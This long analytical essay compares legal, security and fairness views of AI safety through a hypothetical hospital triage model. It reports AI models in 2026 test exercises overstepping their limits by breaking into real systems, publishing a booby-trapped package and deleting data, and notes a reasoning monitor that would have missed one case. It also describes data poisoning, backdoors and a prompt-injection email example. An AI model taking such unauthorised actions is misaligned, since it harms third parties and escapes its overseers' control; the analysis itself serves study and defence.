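The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, that "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" should not trigger liability by themselves. Article 6 contains the binding rule, which limits compensation to the kinds of damage it lists. Other laws, including discrimination law, may still give a remedy. If the model misses a patient in group B and that patient has a stroke, the patient can claim for the stroke.

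The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help customers who lose money through an AI agent acting on their behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any financial losses it causes.

Proving that a learned model is defective could be very difficult, so the rules on proof matter as much as the definition. The patient must initially prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the model's error rates by group. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it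 obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes. A missed heart attack is a less obvious malfunction, because people don't expect triage to catch every case.

A claimant may get the documents and still find the case too complex to prove. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that whichever she cannot prove is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case difficult. The maker can rebut either presumption.

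The maker has a defence if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although a member state may remove this defence for some products. This defence would not cover the triage model's higher miss rate in group B, which anyone could find by counting the misses in each group. The maker can normally argue that a defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software under its control or a missing update needed for safety. If an attacker exploits a security hole that makes the product defective, the maker still owes the patient full compensation. No contract or national ceiling can reduce what she is owed.

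### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national negligence law, including claims for losses that product liability doesn't cover, such as those caused by discrimination by a recruitment system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

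The European Parliament argued over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules on 22 October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made much the same argument in Dublin the week before, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

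Van Sparrentak is right that testing is a gap. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The product directive would probably be little use to a victim like Hugging Face, because a developer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the model on the market or into service, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. The AI Act lets regulators fine a developer, but a fine does not compensate the victim. According to Stanciuc, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

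### Two American cases

American product liability is mostly state law, which judges and juries develop case by case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

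In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) calls this the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Tesla had argued that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) warns that, after this verdict, blaming the driver may no longer work with juries. Tesla's own advertising made it harder to blame the driver. In a staged video from 2016, quoted in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the company told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

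Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. The plaintiffs named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

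In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups, including an association of insurers, reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. They add that more sensitive braking can stop a car for obstacles that are not there and cause a rear-end collision. They also argue that makers will add no safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding three more.

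Florida, with Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, so it is too early to treat the verdict as a settled rule about driver assistance.

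The other case concerns Character.AI, a chatbot app in which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mental health got much worse, and he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October of that year. She alleged, among other things, that the app's design made its characters seem like real people.

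In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida denied most of the defendants' request to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. She ruled that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that she could not consider evidence at this stage of what Google had done about its employees' early concerns.

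Garcia's case will not reach a jury verdict because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it and several similar suits, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

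Conway's distinction between an app and its expressions will be hard to apply to language models, because all their output is expression. If a triage chatbot tells someone with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room, the family will argue that the software was defective, while the maker will describe the advice as information. European courts will face the same problem, because the directive treats AI systems, but not the content of digital files, as products.

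### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn liability into something like private regulation. An insurer that has to pay for injuries at a hospital using an AI model will want to see the hospital's error rates, and can charge less if a nurse double-checks the model's output. Until recently, many general policies did not mention AI, so a business could argue that its policy covered AI by default.

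Insurers are now closing off that argument. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for the industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that one of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Alana McMullin, a defence lawyer, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three of the ISO forms. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian trade report, describes insurers as having gone from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. The insurer Berkley has its own form, which it calls "absolute".

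Whether the ISO wording covers the triage model depends on what kind of model it is. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses". A large language model clearly fits. A program that only outputs a score from one to five might count as producing a response, though a lawyer could argue either side. The exclusion would probably matter more to the maker than to the hospital, which normally relies on separate malpractice cover for patients' injuries.

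Cyber or property policies may still cover business interruption caused by an AI failure, according to Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders. Fenwick compares AI risks to cyberattacks, which insurers first covered by accident, then excluded, and later insured under separate policies. Insurers may treat AI the same way, but so far exclusions are more common than new cover.

### How well liability prevents harm

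The threat of a lawsuit can prevent injuries, as when the hospital buys a second check to avoid paying for ten of them. Critics of relying on liability say that it acts only after somebody is hurt, but that is true only of the lawsuit itself. The threat is weaker if few injured patients are likely to sue and win. If only one in five of the ten did, leaving out the check would cost the hospital $600,000, which is less than the $1 million for the nurses, so a hospital that weighed only these costs would leave it out. At least a third of the ten would need to win for the check to pay for itself.

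Many patients never learn that a model sorted them or that it made a mistake, and the defendant usually has the evidence. In the Tesla case, an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations. The European rules on disclosure and presumed defects work well, but only for people who already suspect the model. American punitive damages can, in theory, restore the defendant's incentive to prevent harm. If only one victim in five wins, the defendant would have to pay five times the loss.

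A company may also find it cheaper to write a disclaimer than to prevent the injury. The maker of the triage model could state in its contract that a nurse must review every patient. At two minutes each, that is more than 3,300 hours a year, about two full-time jobs. If the hospital hires nobody to do this work, the clause prevents no injuries but lets the maker blame a nurse for them. European law limits this tactic, because a warning cannot make a defective product safe and a contract cannot take away the patient's claim. However, the maker and the hospital can still negotiate which of them finally pays, and the one with better lawyers may avoid the cost even if it is best able to prevent the next injury.

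The business groups in the Tesla appeal worry about too much liability, and their argument is stronger for triage than for a driver looking for his phone. With nurses, the hospital pays only for negligence, which comes to $4.5 million if courts would find it in a quarter of the 60 injuries. If courts treated all 40 of the model's injuries as the result of a defect, the bill would be $12 million, even though 20 fewer people were hurt. A hospital might then keep the nurses. The usual reply is that courts will not call every miss a defect, and that most of the extra money goes to patients who would otherwise have borne the loss. Both points are fair, but a rule that is strict for software and lenient for people will still slow some changes that would save lives.

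Liability is weakest against very large harms. A company with $20 million in assets might have a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so by Hand's formula the company should spend $200,000 to remove the danger. But it cannot lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $20,000 a year and it will not spend the money. If the damage occurs, most of the victims will get nothing. Legislators could require such companies to carry enough insurance to cover the damage, as many countries do for nuclear plants, but that only works if insurers will sell it.

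## Safety as protection against tampering

When the engineers estimated four serious injuries per 10,000 patients, they assumed that nobody would try to make the triage model fail. People who work in computer security do not accept that assumption, and they consider a model unsafe if it behaves well only when nobody attacks it.

Their argument depends on the difference between accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Worn parts and confusing symptoms cause problems more or less at random, so past records show roughly how many to expect. An attacker looks for a weakness, exploits it as often as they like and can tell other people about it. If 500 hospitals run copies of the same model, a trick that works at one will work at all of them. Tampering also undermines other evidence of safety. The trial that found a 6.7% miss rate tested one particular model, and the figure is unreliable if someone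 has altered that model since.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) relates this view to the engineers' by defining safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world outside it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A security failure can lead to a safety failure, as when an attacker corrupts the model and a patient with a heart attack then waits two hours.

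The framework helps answer an old criticism of research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to break its own rules. Critics say the bomb-making instructions this research extracts are too crude to help anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that a safeguard has failed even if the output isn't dangerous, and that the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model. Their argument was fair in 2024 and is stronger now that models can do much more.

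### What an attacker can reach

Security specialists usually divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the hospital, confidentiality means outsiders cannot get at patients' records or the model's stored parameters. Integrity means nobody has altered the model or its data without permission, and the model does its job unimpaired. Availability means the model works when the nurses need it.

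Learned models create new ways to breach confidentiality and disrupt availability. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and an outsider may recover whole passages by asking it well-chosen questions. Even finding out that a person's record was in the data can harm that person, for example if all the records came from an HIV clinic. An attacker can also flood the system with fake requests or send inputs designed to take as long as possible to process, and could in this way deliberately cause the Saturday night outage on the engineers' list of hazards.

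Attacks on integrity are more varied and depend heavily on what the attacker can access. Someone with access to the training data can poison it by adding or changing examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. Poisoning may make the model worse at everything, which somebody will probably notice. It may instead plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger. The contractor with a grudge who can edit the hospital's records is well placed to plant a backdoor.

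Most outsiders can tamper only with a model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause the model to give a wrong answer. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a referral letter, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from information because it receives both as text.

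An attacker might also gain access to the file that stores the model's parameters. Someone who steals a copy has the maker's product and can search in private for inputs that the model mishandles. Someone who alters the file can change how the model sorts patients without touching the training data or the letters.

Protection against accidents often doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line, and the same reasoning applies to the hospital's model file. The hospital can store a checksum, a short number calculated from the file, and recalculate it every morning. If a failing disk has damaged the file, the new checksum will almost certainly differ from the stored one. But someone who alters the file on purpose can also replace the stored checksum with one that matches. To detect this, the hospital needs a code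 that can't be calculated without a secret key.

### The average loss and the worst loss

Suppose the triage model reads each patient's referral letter, and one odd phrase in the letter suppresses the urgent flag. By chance, the phrase appears in one referral in a million, or about once every ten years at 100,000 patients a year. Since 12% of patients are urgent, the phrase would hide an urgent case about once every 83 years. An engineer could reasonably put this fault at the bottom of the hazard list.

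For someone who knows the phrase, it works every time. Qi and colleagues give the same odds for the general case, writing that a failure accidentally triggered one time in a million "might be 100% exploited by an attacker". They trace the difference to two mathematical goals. Work on accidents usually tries to minimise the expected loss:

minimise over θ: E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from ordinary inputs

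Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input such as a patient's record, L for the loss that results, and E for the average over all the inputs the model is likely to meet. Work on security tries to minimise the greatest loss that an attacker can cause:

minimise over θ: max L(θ, a), with a any attack in the set A

The set A contains everything the attacker can do, so it comes from the threat model. The two formulas can recommend different models. Suppose the maker offers a second version of the triage model that ignores referral letters. With less information, it misses 900 urgent patients a year instead of 800, but the phrase has no effect on it. Suppose also that someone slips the phrase into the letter template of a group of clinics that together refer 500 urgent patients a year, and nobody notices for a year. As before, one in 20 missed patients is seriously harmed.

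| | Serious harm a year, no attack | Serious harm a year, clinics attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Version that reads the letters | 40 | 63 |
| Version that ignores the letters | 45 | 45 |

The hospital should buy the version that reads the letters if it wants to minimize expected loss over ordinary patients, but the version that ignores them if it wants to minimize loss in the worst case.

An engineer might call this a false choice and say the hospital should include attacks in the average. The version that ignores the letters is better if the chance of such an attack in a given year is above about 21%. The security specialist replies that nobody can know that chance. Records of past accidents help predict future ones, but attackers change their methods, and they may choose this hospital because it calculated that an attack was unlikely.

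The worst-case criterion also has a weakness, because its result depends entirely on what A includes. If A includes the contractor who can rewrite all the training records, the greatest loss is the same for both versions. Either one would miss all 12,000 urgent patients, and 600 would come to serious harm, so the formula can't determine which to buy. Security claims therefore need a stated threat model, just as the engineers' claims need a stated use and setting.

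The criterion can also lead people to discard useful protection. Qi and colleagues point out that a safeguard which a determined attacker can beat may still prevent many accidents, yet security researchers tend to reject a defence once a single attack gets past it. Hardening a model by training it against adversarial examples also often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and sometimes less fair.

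### How much poisoned data it takes

The contractor's chances of success depend on how much of the training data he has to change. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage, which made large models seem hard to tamper with. If a training set contains hundreds of billions of words, an attacker who needs 0.1% of it has to plant hundreds of millions of words.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish, which they chose because it is easy to measure, not for its value to an attacker. The attack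 failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the model learned the backdoor, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

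These results do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a current commercial model, because the models tested were much smaller and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than, for example, writing subtly insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The rule also does not hold for every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, both 40%.

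Adding clean training data can make poisoning worse, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in November in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German but carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or none, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

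The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training cannot separate their effects and mostly ties the German to the task, which is the larger feature. Ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so nothing shows. The clean examples have the same task without the name and without the German influence, which leaves the name as the thing that matters. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the copy shows a fraction F of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present:

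F = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c reflect how readily training ties the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, F is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The formula reproduces the shape of the results, but it does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data, as they did in another model the team tested.

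The effect also occurs outside German. In a small program that recognises handwritten digits, adding clean images to the training data raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another experiment, the poisoned data were examples of cheating on a grading script, each with an instruction to cheat. Qwen3-8B trained only on those examples gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%, while under a normal instruction it stayed close to the model's rate before this training.

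Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they made themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens in commercial training. But it undermines the natural precaution of testing each supplier's data separately. If a company bought referral letters from ten suppliers to train a triage model, a poisoned batch could pass its test and still plant a backdoor once mixed with the other nine.

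### Instructions hidden in a letter

Prompt injection needs no access to training, and it matters most for agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

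To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the assistant's final reply. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not know which model they were attacking, so the models' reputations probably did not affect where they put their effort. However, they had the unusual advantages of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of what happens in real use.

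A rate of 0.5% might be tolerable for an accident, but an attacker can try again. If attempts succeeded independently, the chance of at least one success would be 39% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, but in the competition the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Some strategies also worked across many scenarios and several model families.

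Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios, but even if the scenarios had been picked at random, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

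The route of the attack also matters. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that it processed as an agent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, including some older ones, 19.6% of attack runs succeeded. Rates from different tests are not comparable because each depends on the attacks its designers chose. The hospital should therefore test its own system with its own letters, and keep a model that reads outside text from taking any action that a nurse cannot undo.

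### Between accident and attack

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by intent. It limits safety to unintended harm and defines security as resilience "against intentional attacks" on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Qi and colleagues instead distinguish them by what needs protection, which is the world for safety and the system for security. The two approaches usually give the same result, but not always. If a criminal asks a chatbot with no safeguards to write a fraudulent email and it complies, the harm is intended but nobody has attacked the chatbot, so neither of the intent-based definitions covers the case. Qi and colleagues would call it a safety problem because people outside the system get hurt. It would also be a security problem if the chatbot had safeguards and the criminal got around them.

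The network company Cisco offers a third version. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) put fairness under safety and add accountability to security, on the grounds that people must be able to audit and control agents that act with their permissions.

Intent can be unclear. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as some did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The patient who looks up which symptoms raise the triage score may just be frightened, in which case the behavior isn't an attack, but it isn't quite an accident either. The hospital has to deal with the effect on the queue whatever the patient's motive.

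A harder test of this meaning of safety came in 2026, when AI models were themselves the intruders. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported three break-ins in July and a fourth in September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four as happening during exercises, built by an outside company, in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional computer and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody had poisoned the models, injected instructions or altered their parameters.

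Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers who use the Python language get most of their add-on code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realized they were real.

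Security people attributed the break-ins to poor containment, so the remedy was to close off the access that someone had left open. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar wrote that the break-in at Hugging Face was more about containment than about the attacker, and that Anthropic's report carried the same lessons. Anthropic's first report took a similar view. It treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation.

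By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from midway points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the target company as real in its reasoning but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to.

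Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation. The company thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A separate case suggests that isolation alone is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

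Under Qi and colleagues' framework, the PyPI incident was a safety failure of Claude, because the system harmed the world outside it, and a security failure for the company that owned the database, because an outsider broke in. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ only in which system they put at the centre. A definition based on intent is harder to apply, because it requires an adversary. The people who set the exercise wanted an attack on a fictional machine, and no person wanted the company's database. The definition leaves open whether a model that pursues its task this recklessly counts as an adversary. As TechSpot noted, Anthropic described the incidents in terms of both security and safety, calling them a "failure of operational security" and conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

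Whether an incident is labelled a security problem or a safety problem affects the remedy. A security team would isolate the test environment, check its settings and watch the traffic. Those measures have the advantage of working whatever the model is like. But one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A safety team would try to change how the model behaves when it finds access left open.

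### The harm a secure model can do

The main objection to this meaning of safety is that a perfectly secured model can still do harm, and the incidents also supply the best evidence for this. Mythos 5 was second only to Opus 5 at resisting attacks in the Gray Swan test, where attackers succeeded against it 2.6% of the time. Yet in a simulation of its own incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Anthropic describes the successor, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust model to date on an outside test of prompt injection, but it still behaved harmfully in roughly 30% of runs. These rates come from simulations and may not carry over to real systems, but they show that a model that resists outsiders' instructions can still do damage in pursuit of its own task.

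Security specialists can reply that they offer security as a condition for relying on the rest of safety, not as the whole of it, because a measured miss rate is informative only if the model in use is the one that was measured. This is a good reply, especially where an attacker has something to gain and can reach the system. A triage model that reads letters from hundreds of clinics needs much more protection than one that takes five numbers typed in by a nurse.

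Protecting a model against tampering does not correct the faults it already has. Even if the hospital guarded the parameter file with a secret key, screened every letter and vetted every contractor, the model would still miss 10% of the urgent patients in group B.

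## Safety as non-discrimination in decisions about people

The triage model misses 400 urgent patients a year in group A and another 400 in group B, even though group B is a quarter the size. Discrimination lawyers and fairness researchers consider a model unsafe if it fails one group at twice the rate of another, even if it performs well on average and the hospital guards it well. They apply this test to consequential decisions, which are those that greatly affect someone's life, such as decisions about credit, work, housing or medical care.

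Unequal errors injure people. The model misses 400 urgent patients in group B a year, but would miss 200 if it missed them at the same rate as in group A. One missed patient in 20 comes to serious harm, so the extra misses seriously harm ten people a year. Errors about credit or work don't cause bodily injury, but they can change the course of a life. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who cannot get a mortgage have to rent, and may have to move often.

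Unequal treatment is even harder for its victims to notice than a single mistake, because detecting it requires counting errors by group. A rejected job applicant knows only their own result. Bohdal and colleagues note that people often discover biases in AI systems only after several years of use.

Averages can hide the problem even from people who have the records. The hospital could truthfully announce that it now misses a third fewer urgent patients, although the number missed in group B rose from 360 to 400. Separate figures for each group can also hide it. The model misses 10% of urgent patients in B and 5% in A, twice the rate, but the same counts give detection rates of 90% and 95%, a ratio of 0.95, which sounds close to equal. The miss rates are the better guide here because patients are harmed by being missed.

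### Harm without an accident

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had an objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that this definition judges a system by its designer's intentions. They compare three of the paper's problems with real failures. In one, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, but federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could check whether the people supervising the cars were paying attention, but rarely did.

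Raji and Dobbe's discussion of side effects bears more directly on discrimination. A goal that is profitable for the company that builds a system can harm other people, sometimes with the company's knowledge. Suppose a lender's model turns down reliable borrowers in a poor district because checking their records costs more than their loans would earn. The 2016 definition would not count this as an accident, because the lender expected the result. Raji and Dobbe want the people affected to help set the safety requirements and to have a real way to object. Their workshop paper is short and covers only a handful of cases, none mainly about discrimination. It shows that the 2016 definition leaves out some real failures, but it does not establish how many.

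Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued more broadly in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the field's technical agenda was inadequate by itself, because the dangers depend on who uses AI and for what. They wrote that unchecked technology serves power and profit at the cost of human rights, social justice and democracy. In a passage Albergotti quotes, they concluded: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, adds that marginalised groups suffer harm from systems that are operating normally, as the triage model may be.

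### Three ways to measure equal treatment

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and most belong to one of three families. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives precise definitions.

A model has equal selection rates if it picks the same share of each group. It has equal error rates if its miss rate and its false alarm rate are the same in each group. The third measure is whether the model's output means the same thing for each group. A yes-or-no flag meets this standard if its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, is the same in each group. A score from one to ten meets it if the score is what statisticians call calibrated: among people who score seven, for example, the same share of each group turn out to be true cases.

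| The triage model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients it flags | 18.5% | 26% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 51% | 69% |

Equal selection rates make sense when the goal of a law or institution is to share out something, such as university places, proportionally among groups. In triage they make little sense, because the share of urgent patients can differ between groups. If 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B are urgent, a perfect model would flag patients in group B at twice the rate.

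Error rates matter to an urgent patient, who wants to know how likely the model is to miss them, while PPV matters to a doctor, who wants to know how likely a flagged patient is to be urgent. Unequal PPVs give a doctor a reason to treat two people with the same flag differently. A doctor who learns that the flag is right 69% of the time in group B and 51% of the time in group A has a reason to see flagged patients from group B first.

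### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova proved that when the share of true cases differs between groups, the maker of an imperfect model cannot give those groups both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values (PPVs).

The proof only requires counting. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p are true cases. The model flags all the true cases except those it misses, so the number of right flags is pN × (1 − miss rate). Because PPV is the share of flags that are right, every right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, all of which fall on the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases. Dividing by that number gives the false alarm rate:

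false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same PPV and miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on p, so if p differs between the groups, their false alarm rates must differ too.

Suppose the maker offers a model with a PPV of 50% and a miss rate of 10% in both groups. In group A it would correctly flag 7,200 of the 8,000 urgent patients. With a PPV of 50%, it must also wrongly flag 7,200 of the 72,000 others, a false alarm rate of 10%. In group B it would correctly flag 3,600 urgent patients and wrongly flag 3,600 of the 16,000 others, a false alarm rate of 22.5%. No model could have equal false alarm rates in the two groups while the other figures stay the same.

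The result helped explain a public dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 Florida defendants in the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPVs and equal miss rates, that difference alone would make the false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap.

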